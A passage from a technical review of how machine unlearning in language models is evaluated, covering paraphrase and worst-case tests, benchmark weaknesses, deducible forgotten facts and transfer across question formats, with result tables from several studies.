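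Testing neighbouring facts, which the model should still know, shows whether it has forgotten the target or stopped working altogether. When Singh and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.2-3B, the model answered none of the questions about the events it was meant to forget, under any wording, which tied for the best result in their comparison. But it also answered none of the questions about facts it was meant to retain, of which the original model had answered 60%. Over-forgetting is especially misleading in paraphrase tests, because damage to the whole model lowers the scores on every wording and so looks like forgetting that reaches every paraphrase.

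The damage is usually less obvious. Jin and colleagues tested a method that steers the activations of Llama-3-8B while it runs. The score on the targets fell from 80 to 35, but the score on neighbouring knowledge fell about as steeply, from 91 to 43. NPO cut the target score further, to 26, and left the neighbours at 73. A test for this damage also needs to cover knowledge close to the targets. When Maini and colleagues used GradDiff to make a model forget 5% of a set of invented authors, scores dropped sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

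Someone still has to decide which facts are neighbours. In RWKU, Jin and colleagues want a model that has unlearned Stephen King to forget who wrote *The Shining* but still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that RWKU assumes the facts to forget and the facts to keep don't overlap, and note that none of its baseline methods does well on both. A similar doubt arises with hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered a model's accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52% to 26%, about what random guessing among four options gives. The benchmark counts those questions as knowledge to keep, but virology is also close to what RMU was meant to remove.

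### Taking the worst of many answers

Singh and colleagues changed both the scoring and the questions. They replaced ROUGE with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges whether a reply is correct given the question and the correct answer. Six people reviewed 360 of its verdicts and nearly always agreed with them, whereas ROUGE matched their judgments poorly. The reviewers saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed the scores by at most one percentage point.

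For the questions, they had three small language models write paraphrases, nine for each RWKU question and fifteen for each question in their own set. They also put every paraphrase to the model a second time, preceded by three retain questions with their answers, to encourage it to answer. The model counts as having forgotten a fact only if it fails every time. With I_ij = 1 if the reply to variant j of question i is correct and 0 otherwise, the score over N questions is

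worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × sum over i of max over j of I_ij

On RWKU, they unlearned knowledge about ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge marked correct. "Once" refers to the original RWKU wording. The gradient ascent run used a low learning rate that left much of the knowledge in place.

| Method | Questions, once | Questions, worst case | Blanks, once | Blanks, worst case |
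|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 61.1 | 78.6 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 68.7 | 44.0 | 73.3 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 22.1 | 4.8 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 31.9 | 48.2 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 33.7 | 55.4 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the original RWKU test greatly overestimates unlearning. The GradDiff result is the clearest evidence for this, since a model that seemed to have forgotten everything could still answer more than a fifth of the ordinary questions. But the scores in the first row rise too, and on the fill-in-the-blank questions they rise more than in any other row. Much of the increase comes from giving every model more attempts.

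Dividing each score by the original model's score in the same column removes part of that effect. On ordinary questions, NPO then keeps 40% of the original's performance when asked once and 64% in the worst case, so the variants uncovered knowledge that the single question missed. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the figure rises only from 58% to 61% for NPO and falls from 55% to 53% for DPO. For these two methods, the higher scores on the blanks are therefore almost no evidence about whether forgetting depends on wording. When Singh and colleagues ranked the methods by worst-case accuracy instead of ROUGE, no method moved by more than one place.

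The arithmetic shows how strict the worst case is. If each of n variants leaks the answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each variant of a question independently has a 10% chance of leaking the answer, the chance that at least one of five variants leaks it is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. With 18 variants (nine paraphrases, each with and without the extra examples), it is 0.85. Real variants are not independent, and if the same few questions leak under every wording, the worst-case rate stays close to 10%. Correct guesses add up in the same way. A model that guesses at random between yes and no will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

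This strictness makes sense for a person with a right to deletion, since one successful question is enough to expose the information. It is less suitable for measuring how far forgetting carries over from the listed wording to paraphrases, because it compares one attempt at the listed question with many at the paraphrases. Averaging over paraphrases, with one attempt at each, is a fairer comparison, provided the original model takes the same test. Singh and colleagues use the average for the retain questions, where they want to know how the model usually performs.

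### How far to trust the metrics and benchmarks

Dorna and colleagues tested how well the metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 versions on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores above a randomly chosen one that wasn't. A metric that can't distinguish the two groups has an AUC of 0.5.

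| Metric | AUC |
|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 |
| ROUGE on paraphrased data | 0.89 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 |
| Answer probability on paraphrased data | 0.71 |

Paraphrasing made ROUGE better at telling the models apart and answer probability worse, so it doesn't always improve a test. A metric with an AUC of 0.71 still puts nearly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Even a metric that picked out the 30 ignorant models perfectly could miss suppression, because those models had never learned the facts, while an unlearned model did learn them and may only be suppressing them. Dorna and colleagues therefore also retrained unlearned models briefly on the forget set to see whether the knowledge returned faster than in the reference. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 out of 1 on this second test, because many models that seemed to have forgotten the facts recovered their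 scores too quickly.

Thaker and colleagues criticize the benchmarks. Of the 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 that they reviewed, 82% judged success with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. When the two sets are easy to tell apart, a method can do well by recognizing which set a question belongs to. To show this, they wrote a filter that searches the question and the reply for the name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. On TOFU, the filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions to forget and none of the others, without changing the model's parameters. The one question that got past it gave only the author's surname. Rewording the questions would not expose such a filter as long as the name still appeared in the question or the reply.

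ECO is a published method that uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material. The testing software put a line naming the topic before each question, and the topics to retain often included the word "college". Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier in an early version of ECO had learned to look for that word. Without the line, its accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than guessing. A test of paraphrases therefore needs questions that the developer did not use while building or tuning the method. Singh and colleagues use paraphrases in some of the training on their own set, so they generate the training and test versions with different models.

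Questions that test what the model should retain also need varied wording. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on ordinary subjects and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts RMU trains on. The right answer was still available, and the original model generally scored slightly higher than before, but the model unlearned with RMU scored about 28 percentage points lower across all subjects. On TOFU, they combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A model trained to refuse tended to refuse both, although it could answer the second question alone. The standard retain questions had not revealed either weakness.

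### Related texts that lie far from the list

Writing paraphrases by hand takes work, and a tester may only think of the obvious ones. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate a second test set automatically. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set and collect texts that this training makes more probable. They then alter these texts to move them away from the forget set in embedding space, where each text is a row of numbers and texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. This produces what they call a surrogate set, which is fluent text that the model can partly learn from the forget set but that does not resemble it.

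They applied NPO and RMU to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and texts on biological weapons as forget sets. In 61.1% of the cases, a metric's average scores on the forget set and its surrogate were more than half a standard deviation apart, and in most of these the surrogate looked less forgotten. That threshold is modest, since two bell curves half a standard deviation apart still overlap by about 80%.

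The finding shows that low scores on the listed texts do not guarantee low scores on related ones, but it is less informative about paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase means almost the same as the original and should lie close to it in embedding space, so a procedure that pushes texts away from the list tends to discard paraphrases. Training on a novel also makes its genre, vocabulary and style more probable, and a surrogate may share those without repeating any facts from the book.

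Jia and colleagues accept this, because they are interested in everything a model derives from the forget set. They argue that many people would expect a model that has unlearned a novel to get worse at fan fiction based on it. Whether it should get worse depends on the request, since a model retrained without the novel could still have learned from the fan fiction itself. RWKU would treat some related texts as knowledge to protect, as with the actor in *The Shining*, so a method that did well on the surrogates could do badly on the neighbours.

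A surrogate tests the same content only if it requires the same fact as the listed text. The reworded question about King's year of birth meets that condition. A sentence about another horror novelist's birth could also pass as a surrogate, but the model should still complete it correctly after unlearning.

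## How much forgetting carries over to reworded questions and related facts?

UGBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests 13 unlearning methods on questions outside the forget set. Gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO account for nine of them, because each is run alone, with the ordinary retain term, and with the KL term. Two more are task-vector subtraction and the simplified Who's Harry Potter method. Another, ULD, trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's next-token scores from the original model's. The last method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a prompt that tells it to answer as if it had never known the subject.

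Wang and colleagues ran these methods on Phi-1.3B, a small Microsoft model, and on LLaMA2-7B. For TOFU, they used reworded questions that come with the dataset but don't count toward its standard scores. They also used 200 questions about the Harry Potter books, 50 of which the models were meant to forget, and had GPT-4 reword them. Gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO ran for five epochs, while the reinforced copies for task vectors and Who's Harry Potter trained for ten. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that each method left the models about equally useful, which limits how aggressively each method can unlearn the forget set.

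The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B with 5% of TOFU as the forget set. All scores are out of 100, and "probability" is the length-corrected answer probability.

| Method | Probability, listed | Probability, reworded | ROUGE, listed | ROUGE, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 15 | 12 | 40 | 36 |
| Prompt only | 90 | 64 | 64 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent | 83 | 60 | 73 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 85 | 60 | 75 | 46 |
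| Refusal training with ordinary retain term | 87 | 65 | 37 | 28 |
| NPO | 84 | 61 | 71 | 47 |
| Task vectors | 79 | 60 | 68 | 45 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 81 | 53 | 97 | 51 |
| ULD | 98 | 64 | 94 | 50 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods generalize poorly to reworded questions. After gradient ascent, the model still assigns a probability of 60% to the correct answer to a reworded question, compared with 12% for the retrained reference. But it assigns 83% to the answer to a listed question, so it has hardly forgotten even the wording it was trained on. The tuning helps explain this, as gradient ascent left the model with a usefulness score of 61.2, above the retrained reference's 59.3 and only about a point below the 62.3 of the model with unchanged parameters.

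### Estimating the original model's score

We need the original model's scores on both the listed and reworded questions to tell whether the listed wording lost more. Wang and colleagues don't report them, but two of their results give a rough idea. The prompt-only model, which has the original parameters, gives the answers to reworded questions a probability of 64%. The prompt probably lowers that figure somewhat, since the answer probability is 90% on the listed questions it is meant to suppress, compared with 99% on retained questions, which the model had memorized in the same way. Refusal training with the KL term left the reworded questions at 71%, the highest figure for any method. Since training a model to refuse is unlikely to make the right answer more probable, the original score on reworded questions was probably around 70%.

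With 99% for the listed questions and 71% for the reworded ones as the original scores, the share of knowledge that remains after gradient ascent is

listed: (83.4 − 14.6) / (98.9 − 14.6) = 0.82

reworded: (60.2 − 12.3) / (70.6 − 12.3) = 0.82

The prompt-only scores give 0.91 and 0.92 instead. For NPO, the estimates are 0.83 and 0.84, or 0.92 and 0.95. The 5% results therefore show weak forgetting, but they don't show that gradient ascent or NPO made the model forget the listed wording more thoroughly than the reworded one.

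The comparison is cleaner for Harry Potter because the prompt had almost no effect there. With the prompt, LLaMA2-7B still gave the listed answers a probability of 99.7%, so its 94.8% on the reworded questions should be close to the original score. Gradient ascent lowered the probability to 68.7% on the listed questions and 66.1% on the reworded ones, compared with 19.4% and 19.6% for the reference. The remaining share is 61% for the listed wording and 62% for the reworded one, and for NPO it is 57% and 58%. The partial forgetting carried over almost completely, but it made little difference to what the model wrote, since ROUGE scores stayed above 90 for both methods under either wording.

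Phi-1.3B forgot more of the Harry Potter answers. Several methods lowered its score on the reworded questions to between 32% and 45%, compared with 14% for its reference.

Averages can hide individual failures. Wang and colleagues asked a model unlearned with ULD which genre the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was most known for, and it wrongly answered "travelogue". When they asked which genre of literature he was "best recognized" for, it correctly answered French literature.

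### Stronger forgetting on the 1% split

With only 1% of TOFU to forget, gradient ascent and NPO reached much further. The table shows answer probabilities on reworded questions for LLaMA2-7B.

| Method | 1% to forget | 5% to forget | 10% to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Prompt only | 69 | 64 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 29 | 60 | 59 |
| NPO | 31 | 61 | 61 |
| GradDiff | 63 | 60 | 57 |
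| Task vectors | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| ULD | 46 | 64 | 41 |

After gradient ascent on the 1% split, about a quarter of the original model's lead over the reference remains, if the prompt-only score stands in for the original's. The model never trained on these wordings, so most of the forgetting must have carried over from the listed ones. Usefulness was 60.4, almost the same as on the 5% split. A smaller list may let a method suppress each answer further before damage shows elsewhere, but different learning rates could also explain the result. Adding the ordinary retain term to gradient ascent (GradDiff) undid nearly all of the effect.

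The same models compare differently on ROUGE. On the reworded questions of the 1% split, gradient ascent scored 43, against 44 for the prompt-only model and 37 for the reference. These scores span only seven points, which leaves little room to detect forgetting. By contrast, refusal training combined with the ordinary retain term on the 5% split taught the model to refuse reworded questions as well. Its ROUGE on them fell to 28, below the reference, but the answer probability stayed at 65%.

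Wang and colleagues also reworded the answers, again on the 1% split. After refusal training, a reworded answer had a probability of 17.5% following the listed question and 17.9% following the reworded one. For task vectors, Who's Harry Potter and ULD, the two figures also differed by at most a little over one percentage point. Once the answer was reworded, rewording the question too made little difference. The probabilities are hard to interpret without those of the original model and the reference model.

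### SAUL

In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) found much better transfer to paraphrases. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had a GPT model write one paraphrase of each TOFU question, with instructions to change the sentence structure and avoid copying more than three words in a row. Their method, also called SAUL, stops raising the loss on the forget set once it passes a chosen threshold, and its "sharpness-aware" training is meant to keep that loss high even if the parameters shift slightly.

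Choi and colleagues compared SAUL with several other ways of combining a forget loss and a retain loss. "Single AdamW" uses one optimizer for both losses, and "Dual AdamW" keeps separate running statistics for each. Sharp Min–Max, like SAUL, is sharpness-aware. BLUR prioritizes forgetting in a two-level optimization, while PDU maximizes forgetting within a limit on damage to the retain set. The researchers tuned most methods to bring ROUGE on the listed questions to about 0.03 out of 1, then tested the paraphrases without further tuning. They also had GPT-5.1 judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

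| Method | ROUGE, listed (1% split) | ROUGE, reworded (1% split) | Judged correct, listed (10% split) | Judged correct, reworded (10% split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Single AdamW | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Dual AdamW | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Sharp Min–Max | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| BLUR | 0.28 | 0.44 | 28.8% | 27.0% |
| PDU | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
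| SAUL | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Methods that almost eliminated correct answers to the listed questions did nearly as well on the reworded ones. On the 1% split, the judge marked only 1.5% of SAUL's replies to reworded questions correct, compared with 50% for the original model. SAUL's ROUGE of 0.13 on those replies looks like an exception, but the score varied widely across five runs.

BLUR and PDU, which forgot less on the 1% split, lost a much larger share of their correct answers on the listed questions than on the reworded ones. The judge accepted 8% of PDU's replies to the listed questions and 37% of its replies to the reworded ones. Relative to the original model, PDU kept 10% of the correct answers under the listed wording and 73% under the new one. For BLUR the figures are 44% and 98%, so unlearning had almost no effect on its answers to the paraphrases. The forget set on this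 split has only 40 questions, but both methods also had little effect on paraphrases on the 5% split, where the judge accepted 59% of PDU's replies to reworded questions and 61% of BLUR's, compared with 61.5% for the original model.

SAUL's special features do not seem to explain the good transfer. On the 1% split, a version without sharpness-aware training on the forget set answered 1.0% of the reworded questions correctly, and Dual AdamW answered 0.5%. Both methods, like SAUL, suppress the listed answers very strongly.

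Such strong suppression also damages the model's other abilities. On the 1% split, the model's accuracy on retained questions fell from 90% to 68% with SAUL and to 50% with Single AdamW. Some replies also became incoherent. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, the model trained with Dual AdamW gave a wrong first name and then repeated the word "experience". But general damage can't explain all of the transfer. BLUR and PDU reduced accuracy on retained questions more than SAUL did, to 63% and 60%, yet the models trained with them still answered many of the reworded questions about forgotten authors.

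The target of 0.03 is also far below the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B scored without having seen the invented authors, so it is probably lower than a retrained model would score. That may suit someone who wants the facts gone, but it does not meet a request to undo the influence of the training records.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in forgetting strength explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept usefulness high, so most methods left the answers probable under every wording. Choi and colleagues suppressed the listed answers almost completely and accepted more damage to the rest. The same pattern appears within UGBench when Wang and colleagues vary the strength of their method, PERMU, on Phi-1.3B. At the weakest setting, the answer probability was 36% on the listed questions and 29% on the reworded ones. At a stronger setting, both fell to 3%, and usefulness dropped from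 50.5 to 39.7.

Strength cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gradient ascent made the model forget only some of the Harry Potter answers, but that forgetting carried over almost fully. PDU caused more forgetting on the 1% split of TOFU, but little of it carried over. These results differ in method, data, model size and what they measure. Answer probability is averaged over every token of the listed answer, including predictable words such as the author's name, whereas a judge decides whether the decisive word or date in the model's own reply is right. If a reworded question makes the correct genre slightly more likely than a wrong one, the judge's verdict can flip while the average probability barely changes.

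The measured leak rate also depends on how many paraphrases are tried per question. Choi and colleagues tried one. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the protocol of Singh and colleagues, whose worst-case score counts a single leak among many attempts as a failure. If each paraphrase had an independent 1.5% chance of leaking a fact, about 24% of the facts would leak at least once in 18 attempts. Real paraphrases are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a method that looks almost perfect with one paraphrase per question might still leak a noticeable share of the facts to someone who tries many.

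### Another name, a reversed question and one further step

UGBench also uses ZsRE, a dataset of short factual questions, to test three kinds of question that go beyond rewording. Suppose the list contains "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", with the answer Prince William. The alias version asks about the son of "Charles Philip Arthur George". The reversed version asks who Prince William's father is. The one-step version asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son, so the model has to identify the son first.

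The table shows answer probabilities for LLaMA2-7B, which Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on ZsRE before unlearning.

| Method | Alias | Reversed | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Prompt only | 49 | 78 | 68 |
| Gradient ascent | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| NPO | 83 | 69 | 93 |
| Task vectors | 80 | 84 | 93 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 84 | 86 | 95 |
| ULD | 81 | 55 | 68 |

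All the scores are far above the reference's. Gradient ascent and NPO did somewhat better on reversed questions than on aliases, and hardly affected the one-step questions. The prompt did best on aliases, perhaps because the instruction applies to the person whatever name the question uses. The prompt also lowered the usefulness score to 57, compared with 68 for gradient ascent.

These figures are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem, because Wang and colleagues give no scores for the listed ZsRE questions, and the methods may have failed on those too. An answer probability above 90% on one-step questions also suggests that the model had learned many of the answers directly during fine-tuning instead of working them out. There may also be a copying error, because the reference's scores for aliases and reversed questions agree to two decimal places in every column even though the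 sets contain different numbers of questions.

### Deducing a forgotten fact

A model can also reveal a forgotten fact without answering any question about it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with three invented people. The fact to forget is

(Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)

which means that Camila's child is Wyatt. The model still knows two other facts:

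A: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)

B: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)

One of the rules for family relationships is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, the left side matches B and A, and the right side is the forgotten fact. Anyone who gets the model to output A and B can make this deduction, even if the model doesn't. In a real family Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but the deduction would still be a good guess.

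Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if no chain of rules can recover it from what the model still knows. In the example, the model has to lose the target and either A or B. It doesn't have to lose both, so there are two minimal sets of facts to remove: the target with A, and the target with B. If U is the set of facts that a method actually removed, then

recall = max over minimal sets U\* of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

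Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model retains. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing the target and A gives 1 for both. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 0, because B did not need to be removed. A recall below 1 means the method has not fully removed even the best-matching minimal set, so a recall of 0.8 can still leave the target deducible.

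Realistic families have many more connections. If Xavier's wife is Camila, her husband must be Xavier, so removing B alone may not help. To test such cases, Wu and colleagues built EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 100 invented people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Unlearning a single target can require removing more than ten facts. Two of the ten rules for "child" also treat a child's husband or wife as a child, which adds some connections that most people would not accept. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the dataset and then unlearned 55 facts, one at a time.

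None of the four methods tested reached 0.8 on both measures. The table shows the accuracy that remained once recall was at least 0.8.

| Method | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

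Gradient ascent could remove a single target fact alone with little damage. To remove most of the facts that imply it, the method had to erase more than a fifth of everything else the model had learned from the dataset. On the two Llama models, this included about 40% of the other family relationships but less than 20% of the biographical facts. The forgetting spread mainly to related knowledge, but much of the lost knowledge had no bearing on the target.

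This is not surprising, since the list contained only the target fact and the loss included no information about which other facts implied it. The larger models did better, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they represent the connections between facts more fully. That is a conjecture, because the models also differ in age, training data and design.

A model retrained without any statement that Wyatt is Camila's child could still learn A and B from other records. Deep unlearning therefore matters only when someone wants the fact itself to be unrecoverable. Even then, A may be a fact about Wyatt and Xavier that neither asked to have removed.

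### Adding the supporting facts to the list

Fixed rules for inferring one fact from others work for family trees but not for most real knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead record related facts as a graph, with a score for the model's confidence in each. They then ask a strong language model whether the fact that was meant to be forgotten still follows from them. They find that existing tests tend to overestimate how much a model has unlearned.

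*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from a related team, applied a similar test to much larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B-Base. The team used facts about Harry Potter that the models had learned in pretraining. For example, a model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The team chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, which are chains of other facts that together imply the target fact.

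They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they could find, and the targets with a selection of supporting facts. Their method, DUMIC, makes this selection by looking for the set of facts that breaks every path it has found and in which the model has the least total confidence. It therefore tends to select facts that the model holds less firmly.

A path's score depends on its weakest fact. If unlearning lowers the model's confidence in that fact from 0.8 to 0.4, the path scores 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. It scores 1 if the model gets any fact on the path wrong. The table gives the average path score and the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer didn't change. A higher path score means that the supporting knowledge is weaker.

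| Method and forget set | Qwen, paths | Qwen, neighbours | Gemma, paths | Gemma, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent, all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, DUMIC selection | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| NPO with retain term, targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| NPO with retain term, all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
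| NPO with retain term, DUMIC selection | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, training on the targets alone weakened the supporting paths considerably. Some of this may be due to overlap in the forget set, since the story's facts are so closely connected that one target can also support another. Adding all the supporting facts weakened the paths further but severely damaged neighbouring knowledge, especially in Gemma. Adding only the selected facts gave a better balance between weakening the paths and preserving neighbouring knowledge, although the higher path scores are partly to be expected because the test covers facts that are now on the list. The path score also leaves out the target itself and doesn't test whether the model can combine the facts that remain.

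The effect on supporting facts again depended on how strongly training changed the model. When Wang, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, gradient ascent on the targets alone scored only 0.11 on the paths. NPO scored −0.17, which means the model became more confident, on average, in the weakest supporting facts.

The search for supporting facts misses some of them. DUMIC asks the model about each person or thing it has reached so far, and also decodes names from the model's internal activations that its replies leave out. This produced 1,376 usable paths in Gemma, whereas a search of a graph built from the books found 2,794. Results also got worse as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the path score averaged over five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The team suggests that missed paths caused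 some of the decline.

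## Does forgetting carry over to other question formats and languages?

A paraphrase usually keeps the format of the listed question. Rewriting it as a fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice question, or translating it into Hindi, changes more than the wording, so a method that handles paraphrases may still fail on these versions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* tested other formats on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the famous people in RWKU.

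The team used prose about each person, such as a short description of Stephen King, for gradient ascent and NPO. For refusal training and DPO, they used questions with a refusal as the desired answer. One question was about the fictional town in Maine where King sets many of his stories. The team then measured the probability, in percent, that each model gave to the correct answer in three formats.

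| Method | Direct questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.06 | 77.46 | 71.48 |
| Refusal training | 19.29 | 51.10 | 67.43 |
| DPO | 23.54 | 56.30 | 68.30 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.50 | 39.54 | 57.16 |
| NPO | 24.50 | 36.12 | 57.45 |

The relative reduction is the fall divided by the original score. For refusal training it is

direct questions: (46.06 − 19.29) / 46.06 = 58%

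fill-in-the-blank: (77.46 − 51.10) / 77.46 = 34%

multiple choice: (71.48 − 67.43) / 71.48 = 6%

For gradient ascent the same calculation gives 42%, 49% and 20%. The paper calls this unevenness "form-dependent bias".

The contrast between direct questions and blanks is weaker than the percentages imply. Refusal training lowered the probability by 27 points on direct questions and 26 points on blanks, so the effect on blanks is smaller only relative to their higher starting score. The direct questions and blanks also cover different facts. But each multiple-choice item covers the same fact as one of the blanks, and the probability fell by only 4 points on the multiple-choice items, compared with 26 on the blanks.

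### How much of the gap is guessing?

With four options to guess from, complete forgetting would lower the multiple-choice score from 71.48 to about 25, not to zero. The share of the possible fall that each method achieved is

refusal training: (71.48 − 67.43) / (71.48 − 25) = 9%

gradient ascent: (71.48 − 57.16) / (71.48 − 25) = 31%

The correction makes little difference for refusal training, since 9% is still far below the 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions. For gradient ascent, it removes more than a third of the gap between fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions.

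The true floor may also be higher than 25%. One item gives King's full name and birth date and describes him as an American ____, with author, actor, musician and painter as the options. A model with little information about King could still pick "author" as the most likely answer. If the floor were 38%, gradient ascent would have achieved about 43% of the possible fall, as much as on direct questions. Refusal training would match its own result on direct questions only if the floor were above 64%, which is hard to believe. The other formats have floors too, because "author" is also a fair guess for a blank. Allowing for those floors would widen the gap again. The floors remain unknown without a retrained reference model.

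### Refusals tied to a format, and answers in new tokens

Refusal training and DPO show one of two patterns of failure the paper describes, which it calls cross-task transfer failure. Both methods teach the model to continue a certain kind of prompt with "I don't know". A list of options doesn't look like that kind of prompt, so the model picks an option.

Gradient ascent and NPO, which don't depend on questions in this way, make "1947" less likely in text about King, including in answers to direct questions and in filled-in blanks. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter. No text on the list gives "(b)" as an answer about King, so training hasn't made that letter less likely, and the model can still identify the right year and write its letter. The paper calls this unseen token generalization failure.

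Multiple choice alone can't establish that explanation, because the options also make the task easier. The paper's benchmark, ORT, therefore adds a format without options, where the model must write the answer character by character. For example, when asked for King's pseudonym, it should write "B_a_c_h_m_a_n". The answer is the same as for the direct question, but the single letters are different tokens from those of the whole name.

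ORT covers 200 famous people and has eight tasks, since it uses each of the four formats to test both knowledge to forget and knowledge to retain. The team ran it on the same Llama model and on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Llama scores for the three formats above are identical to those of the preliminary test, so ORT's new evidence comes from the spelled answers, the retain questions and Mistral. The table gives the relative reduction in score, in percent, first for the forget questions and then for the retain questions. A minus sign means the score rose.

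| Format | Llama, refusal training | Llama, gradient ascent | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58 / 48 | 42 / 8 | 33 / 13 | 42 / 16 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 34 / 29 | 49 / 21 | 24 / 35 | 41 / 16 |
| Multiple choice | 6 / 5 | 20 / 8 | 11 / 12 | 3 / 1 |
| Spelled answer | 19 / 14 | 15 / 4 | −3 / −7 | 55 / 42 |

The spelled answers on Llama are good evidence for the token explanation. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of the direct answer by 42%, but reduced the probability of the same answer spelled in single letters by only 15%. Guessing can't account for this, since a model has almost no chance of spelling an unknown name by luck. On Mistral, gradient ascent harmed the spelled answers that the model was meant to keep nearly as much as those it was meant to forget. The team attributes its apparently better results on spelled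 answers than on any other format to general damage.

Mistral is the clearest case of forgetting that failed to carry over to multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent made the facts 41% less probable as fill-in-the-blank answers, but it lowered the model's multiple-choice score on the same facts by only 3%, which is 5% of the possible drop to the 25% floor.

Refusal training also suppressed facts the models were meant to keep. On Llama, it cut the probability of direct answers by 58% for facts to forget and by 48% for facts to keep. On Mistral's fill-in-the-blank questions, it lowered scores more for the facts to keep. Much of the drop in the forget scores therefore comes from a habit of refusing certain kinds of question, whoever the question is about. Results on general benchmarks fit this reading. Refusal training and DPO clearly lowered Llama's score on TriviaQA, which asks open questions,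 but had little effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which the team ran as multiple choice.

ORT also tests rather weak forgetting. In a sample of Llama's replies, all four unlearned versions still named Richard Bachman when asked directly for King's pseudonym. The experiments with paraphrases suggested that stronger suppression often carries over better. ORT's results show that partial forgetting is uneven across formats, but because it reports only one setting for each method, they don't show whether harder training would make it more even.

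### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

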